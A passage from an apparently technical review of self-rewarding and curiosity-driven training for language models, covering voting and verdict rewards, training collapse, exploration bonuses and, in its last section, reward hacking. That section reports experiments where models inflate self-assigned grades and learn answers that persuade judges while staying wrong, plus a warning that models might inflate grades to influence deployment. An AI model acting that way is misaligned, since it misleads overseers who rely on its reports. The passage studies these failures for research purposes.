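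He and colleagues call this reward external, which they define as independent of the model's internal state. They justify the category with examples such as compilers and proof checkers, which do not get worse as the model changes. But in the Countdown experiment, the model in training gave the verdicts, so this was a verdict reward like that of Yuan and colleagues. The results also depended on the wording of the checking prompt, which confirms that the checker was not independent. The smaller base model improved with only one of two prompts, while its instruction-tuned version improved with both, rising from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

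The result therefore counts against the view that all self-judging merely sharpens, though He and colleagues made that claim only about confidence and voting rewards. The result is also narrow, because Countdown is unusually easy to check and the comparison reward had collapsed into repetition in their earlier tests. Voting declined more slowly, so it would have been a stronger baseline.

### Information and computation

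The model in the Countdown loop received no outside observations, yet it learned to solve puzzles it had previously failed. Whether it gained information depends on the definition of information. In Claude Shannon's theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty, and processing a fixed source can't add to the information it contains about the world. A model that trains only on its own output is processing its own weights, so by this measure it gains no new information about the world.

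But Shannon's measure ignores the cost of computation. Anyone who knows how to multiply already has all the information needed to factor 8,051, but few people could say without some work that it is 83 × 97. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, therefore use a measure that depends on the learner's resources. For data X, they look for the model P*, within a limit on size and computing time, that minimises

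|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The length of that model's description, |P*|, measures the structure the learner can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to the learner. A string of zeros and a run of random digits both score low on structure, like Schmidhuber's dark room and white noise. Learners learn most from data between these extremes. A pattern that looks random to a small model may be learnable by a larger one.

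A model can teach itself by generating problems together with their answers. For example, it can multiply two primes and then practise factoring the product. Such practice can give it an ability it did not have, using correct labels and no outside observation. Liu and colleagues argue that self-training succeeds when one direction of a task is easy and the reverse is hard but still within reach. They also expect any loop with a fixed source to run out, and they want such systems to seek outside material.

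Their measure doesn't depend on whether the data is correct, however. A collection of sums in which the model always forgets to carry contains plenty of learnable structure. The Countdown checker can catch such errors because the problem states a target that a wrong expression fails to reach. A vote has no comparable test, so it can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently. Computation also can't settle questions of fact that the model's knowledge leaves open. For example, someone has to try the switches in an unfamiliar building to find out which one controls a particular lamp.

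### Paying for questions that divide the model

Some systems write their own problems as well as their own answers. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

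r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

A question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree, and 0 if all ten agree. The Solver then trains with a voting reward on the questions on which its answers disagreed.

*R-Zero* combines the two kinds of feedback. As the Solver's answers to a question converge, its reward grows but the Challenger's shrinks, so the Challenger learns to generate questions that the Solver still answers inconsistently. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.9% on seven mathematics benchmarks, up from 42.6%. With an untrained Challenger, the model reached 45.0%, so the choice of questions accounted for much of the gain.

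Neither copy gets any information about whether the common answer is correct, because p̂ measures agreement, not accuracy. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label samples of the questions and found that the vote was right on 79% of them in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. Over the same period, the Solver's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 48% before training to 61%, but the questions got harder faster than the Solver improved. *R-Zero*'s performance usually peaked within a few rounds and then declined. *VisPlay* (2025) reports a similar pattern for questions about images, where the estimated accuracy of the labels fell from 72% to 61% as the model improved.

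Keeping the two copies separate helped, even though they began with the same weights. When one model played both roles, its performance peaked after the first round. By the third, only 33% of its labels were correct, compared with 49% for separate copies in the same test. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

The Challenger's reward also has a version of the noisy television problem. If the Challenger writes the question "I have tossed a coin. Did it land heads or tails?" and the Solver guesses at random, the average reward is about 0.75. The question keeps earning that reward because there is nothing for the Solver to learn. Ambiguous mathematics questions have the same problem. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a related objection to using this reward to teach a model to use tools, because it measures only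 how confused the solver is, not whether the problem would improve its use of tools. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies another limit, that differently worded questions can keep exercising the same underlying skill.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026) shows roughly how much information a majority vote leaves out. It trains a model on questions about videos and determines each right answer by running a program. Across 7,420 groups of eight answers, a majority vote would have chosen the wrong label 52.5% of the time. In 26.3% of the groups, at least one answer was right but lost the vote, so an outside label would have rewarded an answer that voting punished. In another 14.8%, all eight answers chose the same wrong option. An outside label would expose that mistake, but all eight rewards would be equal, so the model could learn nothing through GRPO until it produced a different answer.

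### Hypotheses tested against an environment

Amayuelas and colleagues' main example of a language-model system that meets their first four commitments is *WorldLLM*. In it, Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, use a small text-based game in which water makes seeds grow, and grown plants feed baby animals. A language model predicts what will happen after each action, with a list of written hypotheses H in its prompt. A second language model proposes changes to the list. The system scores each version by how well it predicts the observed transitions:

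score(H) = Σ log p(s′ | s, a, H)

It always accepts a version with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score, which helps it escape poor solutions. A separate agent, a small neural network, explores the game and receives a reward of −log p(s′ | s, a, H) for each transition. If the hypotheses H do not include the fact that water makes seeds grow, watering a seed brings a high reward. Once that fact is added, the reward falls, which gives the agent an incentive to try something else.

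This design avoids the problem that a language model tends to agree with its own text. As with a confidence reward, a hypothesis scores higher when it makes the model more confident, but only if that confidence is in what the game then did. The language models' weights never change, so only the hypotheses can improve the predictions, and these are selected based on the game's responses.

Levy and colleagues measured how far the hypotheses closed the gap between the unaided model's predictions and perfect ones, averaged over training. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean no improvement.

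| What guides exploration | Growing a plant | Feeding a small animal | Feeding a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Learning progress, per transition | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Learning progress, averaged by type of transition | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Same mix of transitions as the test | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Learning progress, the better reward in theory, did worse than random actions unless the researchers first sorted the transitions into types. Its estimates for single transitions were too noisy, and the agent spent most of its time just moving around. Prediction error benefited because the game's more complicated events happened to have longer descriptions, which were harder to predict. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to hold in richer environments.

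The hypotheses were also not very general. With prediction error as the guide, the model's top three predictions included the correct outcome of watering a seed 74% of the time, up from zero. That fell back to zero when the researchers reworded the game's observations. Many of the hypotheses contained copied examples instead of general rules, so the information that had entered the system was useful only for the original wording.

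### An experiment to separate the views

Researchers could tell new observations apart from newly computed consequences by training models on questions whose answers come from different sources. They would generate many small text-based worlds, each with written rules, a display of random digits, and several hidden facts chosen at random, such as which of eight levers opens the exit. Some answers would follow from the written rules after several steps of reasoning, and others would depend on the hidden facts. No model could have memorised the answers, because the worlds would be new.

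Three copies of one model would then train with the same amount of computation, one with a voting reward, one with a verdict reward and one with a curiosity reward. Of these, only the copy with the curiosity reward could act in the worlds. Two more copies would serve as controls, one acting at random and one receiving observations from the wrong world.

A copy that cannot act should stay at one in eight on the hidden facts, and a higher score would mean that the text revealed something about them. The views about self-judging conflict on the questions that follow from the rules, especially those where the model's most common answer was wrong at the start. If training sharpens the answers to each question separately, voting should not correct these wrong answers. If the verdict copy corrects many of them and the voting copy does not, the correction depends on the ability to check an answer,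 as the Countdown result suggests. If both copies do, learning spreads between questions more than the theorem by He and colleagues allows.

The curious copy passes the test if it predicts the levers better than both controls. Beating the copy with observations from the wrong world would show that the improvement came from what it observed, and beating the random copy would show that choosing its own actions helped. Amayuelas and colleagues propose two further checks that would fit here. One is to remove the curiosity reward and see whether the preference for informative actions disappears, and the other is to clear the context and see whether the knowledge survives. A copy that spent its time watching the random digits would receive new observations at every step but know no more about the levers than the copies that never acted.

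## What happens as the reward changes during training

Even when a curious agent collects useful observations, it has to learn from a reward that keeps changing. With the visit-count bonus of 1/√N, the agent receives a reward of 1 on its first visit to a state, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. What it learned from the early rewards soon becomes outdated.

### Outdated estimates of a fading bonus

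Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that an exploration bonus remains in this estimate after the bonus has faded.

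Suppose the estimate for a state covers only the bonus for visiting it. The estimate starts at 1, the bonus for the first visit, and moves a tenth of the way toward each later bonus. After ten visits it is still 0.64, although the tenth bonus was only 0.32. According to Morere and Ramos, agents therefore explore too much and can get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. They could get stuck if unvisited states start with an estimate of zero. An agent would then prefer two familiar states with outdated estimates of 0.64 to a new state with a bonus of 1. Each visit slightly lowers the estimate for the state visited, so the agent would move back to the other one.

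One remedy is to learn two value functions, Q for the external reward and U for the bonus, and to choose actions by Q + κU. Setting κ to zero stops exploration at once, and Q contains no outdated bonus. But U still has to track a bonus that shrinks during training, so exploration may remain poor.

### Adding the visit counts to the state

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action (the Markov property). Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that a visit-count bonus breaks this assumption because it also depends on a history the agent cannot observe.

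For example, suppose a junction leads to two rooms, and the agent has time for two trips. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it enters each room and nothing after that. The junction looks the same before both trips, so a policy without memory must either make the same choice each time or choose at random with the same odds. Always going left earns 1, and tossing a coin earns 1.5 on average. A policy with a record of the rooms already entered would earn 2.

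Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the agent that knowledge. Their method, SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), adds to the agent's state the statistics that determine the bonus. In the example, the agent first sees the junction with counts of (0, 0) and later with counts of (1, 0), so it can go left the first time and right the second. The bonus becomes a fixed function of this larger state. The counts also follow a simple rule, since each step adds one to the count of the state just visited and leaves the others unchanged.

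Including a record of visited cells in the state makes the number of states much larger. A maze with 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible records. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect a neural network to handle this larger number of states better than a changing reward, because it can generalise across similar records.

Their experiments mostly support this. In one maze, where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, agents trained with three different algorithms came close to the best possible performance only when they used SOFE. One of the three had a memory and could in principle have learned to count its own visits, but it still did better when given the counts. To check how agents used this information, the researchers gave them false records that showed every cell but one as visited, and the agents headed for the remaining cell.

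SOFE had mixed results on DeepSea, a grid where the agent must keep taking small penalties to reach a distant reward. The comparison method trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task. With the DQN algorithm on the largest grid, SOFE scored 0.42 and the comparison method scored 0.10. On the second-largest grid, SOFE scored 0.07 with PPO, while the comparison method scored 0.63.

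Exact counts are not available when agents see only images, so Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested E3B, which summarises everything the agent has seen in an episode as a matrix and computes the bonus from it. In randomly generated mazes, agents reached the goal consistently only when the matrix was part of their state.

SOFE does not extend easily to the other curiosity rewards. With prediction error or random network distillation, the reward depends on the weights of a neural network, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues offer no compact summary of those weights. The same problem arises for a language model that judges itself, because the reward depends on all of the model's weights.

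### When good and bad answers become too similar

A curiosity reward should fade as the agent learns, but a self-judging method can lose its training signal while the model still has plenty to learn. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the model learns from the contrast between its best and worst answers. As the model improves, its worst answers improve too, which can shrink the contrast.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the preferred and rejected answers from Llama 3.1-8B over four rounds of self-rewarding. The gap between the answers' scores, as judged by a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and Llama's internal representations of the two answers became more alike.

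The formula for the DPO gradient explains why this matters. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the gradient of the loss is

−β (1 − σ(r̂)) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

Here r̂ measures how much more strongly the model favours y_w over y_l than it did at the start of the round. It begins at zero, so the factor 1 − σ(r̂) begins at ½. The expression in square brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the answers are nearly identical, the two effects almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of this expression is at most C‖h_w − h_l‖, where h_w and h_l are the model's representations of the two answers and C is a number that depends on the pair.

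They conclude that the gradient vanishes and training collapses, but their evidence does not establish this. The theorem allows C to grow as the representations converge. Two paraphrases can also have similar meanings but different words, and the gradients for different words need not cancel. In their own experiment, the original method was still improving, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth. The shrinking score gap supports the weaker conclusion that the model learns less from each pair, because when the two answers are almost equally good, the choice between them depends more on chance and on errors in the model's grading.

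The remedy by Wang and colleagues takes the preferred and rejected answers from different stages of training. For each prompt, the current model and the original model each write seven answers, and the current model grades all fourteen. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen, often one of the original model's, becomes the rejected one. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the preferred answer, it replaces it. The current model then trains on the revised pairs.

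Each round of the researchers' method involves training twice, so they compared two rounds of it with four rounds of the original. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2.0 results for each model, with length-controlled win rates in brackets.

| Model | Original self-rewarding | Temporal self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.4% (3.4%) | 8.2% (3.4%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7% (19.9%) | 29.4% (27.9%) |
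| Llama 3.1-70B | 32.9% (35.6%) | 33.7% (38.7%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% (21.5%) | 35.9% (34.0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% (25.5%) | 35.2% (30.6%) |

The three mid-sized models improved clearly. The smallest model's gain disappeared after the correction for length, and the largest model gained only a few points. Most of the benefit came from the old rejected answers. Without the future model, four rounds of training brought Llama 3.1-8B to 29.1%, or 25.7% after the correction for length.

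The method keeps the contrast large, but the model being trained still grades the answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not work if ordinary self-rewarding brought no improvement. Both their method and ordinary self-rewarding did better when a separate 13-billion-parameter judge graded the answers.

### More problems, more collapse

Voting rewards can fail in the opposite way, by staying strong and pushing the model toward a single answer for every question. He et al. found that whether training collapses like this depends on how many problems the model trains on. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a voting reward on random subsets of DAPO, of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, training on 32 problems never collapsed and training on 512 always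 did.

Every run consisted of 600 updates, each on 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. If repeating the same mistakes too often caused collapse, runs on the smallest set should have been the most likely to collapse.

He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of problems lets the model settle on answers to them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. They see this as a reason to use voting rewards to adapt a model to a small set of target problems. When they trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, it did not collapse, and its accuracy improved both on those problems and on AIME 2024.

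The sharpening theorem cannot explain the threshold because it treats each question in isolation. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the threshold with a model in which the questions share a parameter.

### A race between separate and shared learning

Ding starts with one question that has two possible answers, A and B. The model answers A with probability p, so the log-odds of A are z = log[p/(1 − p)]. The model writes three answers, and each one that matches the majority earns a reward of 1.

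An answer of A matches the majority unless the other two are both B, so it earns the reward with probability 1 − (1 − p)². An answer of B earns it with probability 1 − p². The difference between these is 2p − 1. The model writes A with probability p, and each rewarded A raises z in proportion to 1 − p. It writes B with probability 1 − p, and each rewarded B lowers z in proportion to p. Both products equal p(1 − p), so the average update to z, which Ding calls the drift, is

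F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is zero when p is 50%, because neither answer is favoured. It rises to a maximum of about 0.096 when p is 79%, then falls toward zero as the model becomes certain. With groups of three, GRPO's normalised advantages multiply the drift by √2, which changes the speed of training but not the shape of the curve.

Now suppose there are N such questions, half leaning toward A and half toward B. Each has its own parameter uᵢ, and all of them share a parameter v:

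zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

In a language model, v could represent a preference for a particular number or format, and λ is how strongly it affects each question. An update on one question changes only that question's uᵢ, but every update changes v. With learning rate η, the average change in zᵢ per update is

(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all questions)

The first term is each question's own sharpening, and the second is the shared push. The shared push is zero while the questions are evenly balanced, because their drifts cancel, but random sampling soon upsets this balance.

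Suppose every question starts with 60% confidence in its favoured answer, and chance then moves all of them slightly toward A. The questions that favour A are now at about 62%, with a drift of 0.057 toward A, while those that favour B are at about 58%, with a drift of 0.039 toward B. The average drift is therefore toward A, and the shift grows. If the questions start at 90% confidence instead, the same shift shrinks, because those at 92% have a drift of 0.062 toward A and those at 88% have a drift of 0.080 toward B.

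The shared shift stops growing once each question's own sharpening has brought that question to 79% confidence, so the outcome depends on how far the shift grows before then. Reaching 79% takes longer with more questions, because each one gets a smaller share of the updates. The shift's growth rate does not depend on the number of questions, so a larger set gives it more time to grow.

By the time the questions reach 79%, the shift has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

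Λ = λ²N ln[F*/F(a)]

Here a is the size of each question's log-odds at the start, and F* is the maximum drift. In Ding's simulations, the model collapsed when Λ exceeded about 2.6, which corresponds to a 13-fold growth of the initial disturbance. Solving for N gives the number of problems at which collapse becomes likely:

N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)])

| Initial confidence | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
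| 62% (a = 0.5) | 506 problems | 126 problems |
| 73% (a = 1) | about 4,530 problems | about 1,130 problems |
| above 79% (a > 1.32) | no collapse | no collapse |

The formula is approximate. In the simulations, the threshold at 62% confidence was 536 problems for λ = 0.1 and about 100 for λ = 0.2. In a typical collapsing run, the voting reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. When all the questions started above 79% confidence, none of their answers changed, even when training lasted ten times as long.

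The basic model leaves out generalisation, in which sharpening one question also sharpens the others toward their own favoured answers. With generalisation, every question reaches 79% sooner, so the shared shift has less time to grow. When Ding added strong enough generalisation to the simulations with λ = 0.1, the model did not collapse even with 32,768 problems.

The theory fits two findings by He and colleagues. It predicts a threshold in the number of problems, and it predicts that less confident models will collapse sooner. He and colleagues compared two base models with versions trained further on example answers. Both base models started out less confident and collapsed earlier than their further-trained versions.

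A third finding is harder to reconcile with the theory. In Ding's simulations of GRPO, sampling more answers per problem made collapse less likely, raising the threshold from 548 problems with three answers each to 1,557 with 16. But He et al. found that collapse came sooner with 32 answers per problem than with eight. Both results could hold if sampling more answers raises the threshold but speeds up collapse in problem sets well above it; otherwise, the theory is incomplete.

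Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the value of λ for such a model is unknown. λ = 0.2 is a convenient value for illustration, and the figure of 126 problems is close to the threshold that He and colleagues observed only because of that choice.

### Testing the theory on a small network

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that read six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Brief training on labelled examples brought it to between 82% and 92% accuracy, and it then trained on voting rewards alone. In one of the ordinary networks, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more.

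Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracting one output from the other. This cancels any change that pushes all the outputs the same way. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. Adding back a strong shared bias, a single number that moves every answer together, made 335 of 336 runs collapse. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in these networks. The design requires that swapping the halves reverse the correct answer, so it would not transfer directly to a language model.

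Predicting which networks would collapse was harder. Ding measured the strength of the shared direction in each network before voting training and used it to estimate the risk. Across 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, the predictions matched the majority outcome in 71% of cases. Always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The estimates ranked the runs well by risk but were too low, with an average collapse probability of 46% when 71% of the runs collapsed.

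The theory failed most clearly on an ordinary network with 89% accuracy. The network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Training changed the strength of the shared direction in some of the other networks, which would explain wrong predictions, but it changed little in this one. Ding suspects that the network had other shared directions, or that its initial answers were unbalanced by chance when there were few problems.

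Another experiment supports the first explanation. Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch. In all 24 runs, a large enough bonus stopped the network from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to around 50%. The network instead learned to answer confidently using a rule that split the problems evenly between the two answers and was almost unrelated to the sums.

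### How much exploration is enough

The most common safeguard is to reward exploration, meaning anything that keeps the model's probability spread over several answers to the same question. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (November 2026) calculate how strong this reward has to be. They say a model has collapsed when it gives the same answer to a given question nearly every time, even if it still gives different answers to different questions.

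They find three regimes. If exploration is too weak, the model's probability always ends up concentrated on one answer. If exploration is strong enough, the probability always ends up spread out. At intermediate strengths, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

When the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the model toward giving all n answers equal probability, the lower boundary is exactly 1/n and the upper one is exactly n/(4(n − 1)). For ten answers, these are 0.1 and about 0.28. Suppose the exploration strength is 0.2, one of the ten answers leads, and the other nine are equally likely. If the leader starts with 20% of the probability, a strength of 0.18 is enough to keep it from taking over, so exploration prevents it. If the leader starts with 40%, preventing this would require a strength of 0.27, so it takes over.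 Exploration is therefore most effective early in training.

For a voting reward with ten answers and groups of 16, the boundaries are higher, at 0.36 and 0.77. This may explain why small KL penalties have failed to prevent collapse, since a typical coefficient of 0.001 is hundreds of times too small. The comparison is rough because a KL penalty pulls the model toward its reference model instead of toward equal probabilities. Raising the sampling temperature does not prevent collapse either, since it changes only how quickly the model concentrates on one answer.

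Pulling the model toward equal probabilities also has a drawback, because a model that gives every answer the same probability is useless. A bonus for rare answers can leave one answer the most likely while keeping its probability from approaching 1. If N_a of the G samples in a group give the answer a, each of them gets a bonus of −c log(N_a/G), where c is the bonus's strength.

The last step before collapse, when 15 of 16 samples agree and one differs, determines how strong the bonus must be. The vote gives 1 to each of the 15 and 0 to the differing sample. The bonus adds c log(16/15) to each of the 15 and c log 16 to the differing sample. The differing sample gets the higher total reward if c log 15 is greater than 1, so c must exceed 1/log 15, or about 0.37. For groups of G samples, the threshold is 1/log(G − 1).

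This assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the same group, the standard deviation of the voting rewards is only 0.24, so the division widens the gap from 1 to 4.1. A bonus added after the division has to overcome this larger gap, which requires c to be above 1.53. If the model still gives several different answers, the required c is smaller, but still two to three times as large as when the bonus is added before the division.

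| Group size | Bonus before division | After division, varied answers | After division, nearly unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 32 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

Hwang and Hwang tested these thresholds by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They used groups of eight and a bonus of 0.6, slightly above the threshold of 0.51. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had concentrated almost entirely on one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems where its answers were not nearly unanimous at the start. This share was 0% to 2% when the bonus was added before the division, and 62% to 77% when it was added after. In other runs, a bonus added after the division began to work between 1.2 and 1.8, as predicted.

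Another of their experiments shows the limits of considering one question at a time, as the theory does. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 multiple-choice questions, which it answered each with a single letter. It mostly ended up choosing the same letter for all of them. Ding's theory would predict this result, which here occurred in a pretrained language model.

### Why exploration cannot pick the right answer

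In the MATH-500 experiment, the bonus preserved variety but limited the gain in accuracy. The untrained model was right 35.4% of the time when it gave a single answer. Training raised this to 48.1% without the bonus but to only 36.5% with it. However, the bonus increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, from 56.1% to 71.0%.

Hwang and Hwang explain this result with an argument from symmetry. Suppose the model answers 4 half the time and the correct answer, 7, 30% of the time. The bonus is larger for 7 because it is rarer, so 7 may gain on 4. But before 7 could overtake 4, the two would have to become equally likely. Both answers would then get the same reward from the vote and the bonus on average, and the average update would keep them equally likely. The correct answer can therefore come close to the wrong one but cannot pass it. The bonus would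 help an equally rare wrong answer just as much.

The argument applies to the average update on a single question. In practice, random sampling or updates from other questions can change the order of the answers, which is how voting can sometimes correct a wrong majority. But the bonus doesn't favour the correct answer when this happens, so choosing it reliably requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

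Hwang and Hwang added such a signal after training. They used a separate model, trained to grade mathematical reasoning, to choose the best of 32 answers to each problem. Accuracy was 56.9% for the model trained with the bonus and 52.6% for the one trained without it. The untrained model did better than either, with 60.3%.

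## Whether the learner can raise its reward without doing better

A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones has to keep doing so while a learner trains against it. There are four ways to raise a self-computed reward without getting better at the task:

- **Choosing situations that score well.** A curious agent can keep switching channels on a noisy television.
- **Writing answers that persuade the judge.** A wrong answer that looks right earns as much as a right one.
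- **Setting the grade directly.** If the number a model writes is its reward, it can write the highest number.
- **Changing the judge through shared parameters.** When the same weights write and grade, training on the answers also alters the grading.

All four can result from gradient pressure alone, even if the learner doesn't know it is being trained. The learner does something by chance, the reward goes up, and the update makes that behaviour more likely. But ordinary training doesn't reward an answer for making later grading more lenient. A learner that changed its judge on purpose would have to foresee how its answers affect its own training.

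### Choosing what to observe

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. An agent that earns reward for correct predictions would program the box to output something predictable and then stop receiving information from the world. An agent that earns reward for knowledge would not keep using the box, because it can't learn anything from a sequence it wrote itself.

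The prediction-seeking agent resembles a language model rewarded for confidence, except that the model doesn't need a delusion box, because it writes the text whose predictability earns the reward. The knowledge-seeking agent resembles a curious one. The comparison favours curiosity, but Ring and Orseau consider only environments that run as deterministic programs, where the agent could learn anything it can't yet predict. Real static is random and can't be learned, so their argument doesn't rule out a curious agent getting stuck watching the television.

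### Writing one's own grade

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) proves that when a learner can set its own grade, choosing the top grade yields more reward than honest work. The proof assumes that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that one action, always available, earns exactly 1. Honest work earns at most r_task per step on average, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

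Choosing the top grade at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

and no policy can earn more. Working honestly for one step and then doing the best thing possible earns at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r_task = 1 − r_task

If honest work earns 0.8, the learner gives up at least 0.2 in reward on each honest step. This holds even when γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts, so wireheading yields more reward even for a learner that doesn't plan ahead.

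The proof describes the best policy, which training may not find. Africa and Ting expect wireheading under three conditions: the learner can affect the measurement, it keeps that ability from round to round, and manipulation yields more reward than honest work for a sustained period. Their training method compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards. If that average is 0.7, an output that the model grades 0.9 becomes more likely and one that it grades 0.5 becomes less likely, whichever answer was better. The grade is part of the output, so training also makes high grades more likely.

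They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the first condition, the models wrote no grades and their reward was the true score. In the second, they graded themselves but the reward was still the true score. In the third, their own grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from using the grade as the reward.

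The effect was largest in summarisation. When Llama's reward was its grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. Its true score was about 0.20 when it trained on the true score instead. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, reached about 0.92 when grades were the reward and about 0.55 when they were not used in training. On film reviews, the corresponding figures were only about 0.20 and near zero or negative.

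The 0.55 is hard to interpret. Africa and Ting call it overconfidence, but they scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so a model could grade its work fairly and still appear to inflate its grades. The rise from 0.55 to 0.92 is better evidence, because both conditions used the same measure.

Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the sums right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as additive sources of reward. But the grade was the whole reward in this experiment, so a correct sum earned nothing extra. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in training discouraged correct answers.

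The experiments covered only two small models, three tasks and a very simple form of manipulation. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. They also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even if they are removed from the reward, to influence whether people trust it, deploy it or use its outputs as training data.

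### Persuading the judge

In most self-judging methods, the model must produce an answer that it then accepts as judge, so it can't simply give itself any reward it likes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained with DPO to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

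Zhou measured the result with a hidden audit, in which a program compared each final answer with the known one. The known answers never appeared in a prompt or affected training. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

In a related experiment, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against separate, frozen judges. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with seven billion parameters, accepted this persuasive but wrong answer.

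Zhou breaks the gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy into two parts:

gap = (share of answers that are wrong) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share that are right) × (share of right answers rejected)

Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, the gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, or 1 − accuracy. At 20% accuracy the gap can reach 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. When the same model could reason before answering, on a related set of questions, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was 9 points. The bound limits how much persuasion can raise the pass rate above accuracy, but it doesn't predict how much training will raise it.

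The 20% accuracy was artificially low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning, which left many errors for the judge to accept. The flat accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because training on the known answers in the same set-up raised accuracy by only about three points. The rise in the pass rate is stronger evidence, since it disappeared when the reward came from the known answers.

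Judges that took no part in the training also accepted wrong answers from the model. The table shows the share of them that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Llama became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The effect on it looks small, but it also accepted fewer right answers afterwards, 65% instead of 75%. Requiring three families of judge to agree did not solve the problem either. When Zhou used their agreement as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%.

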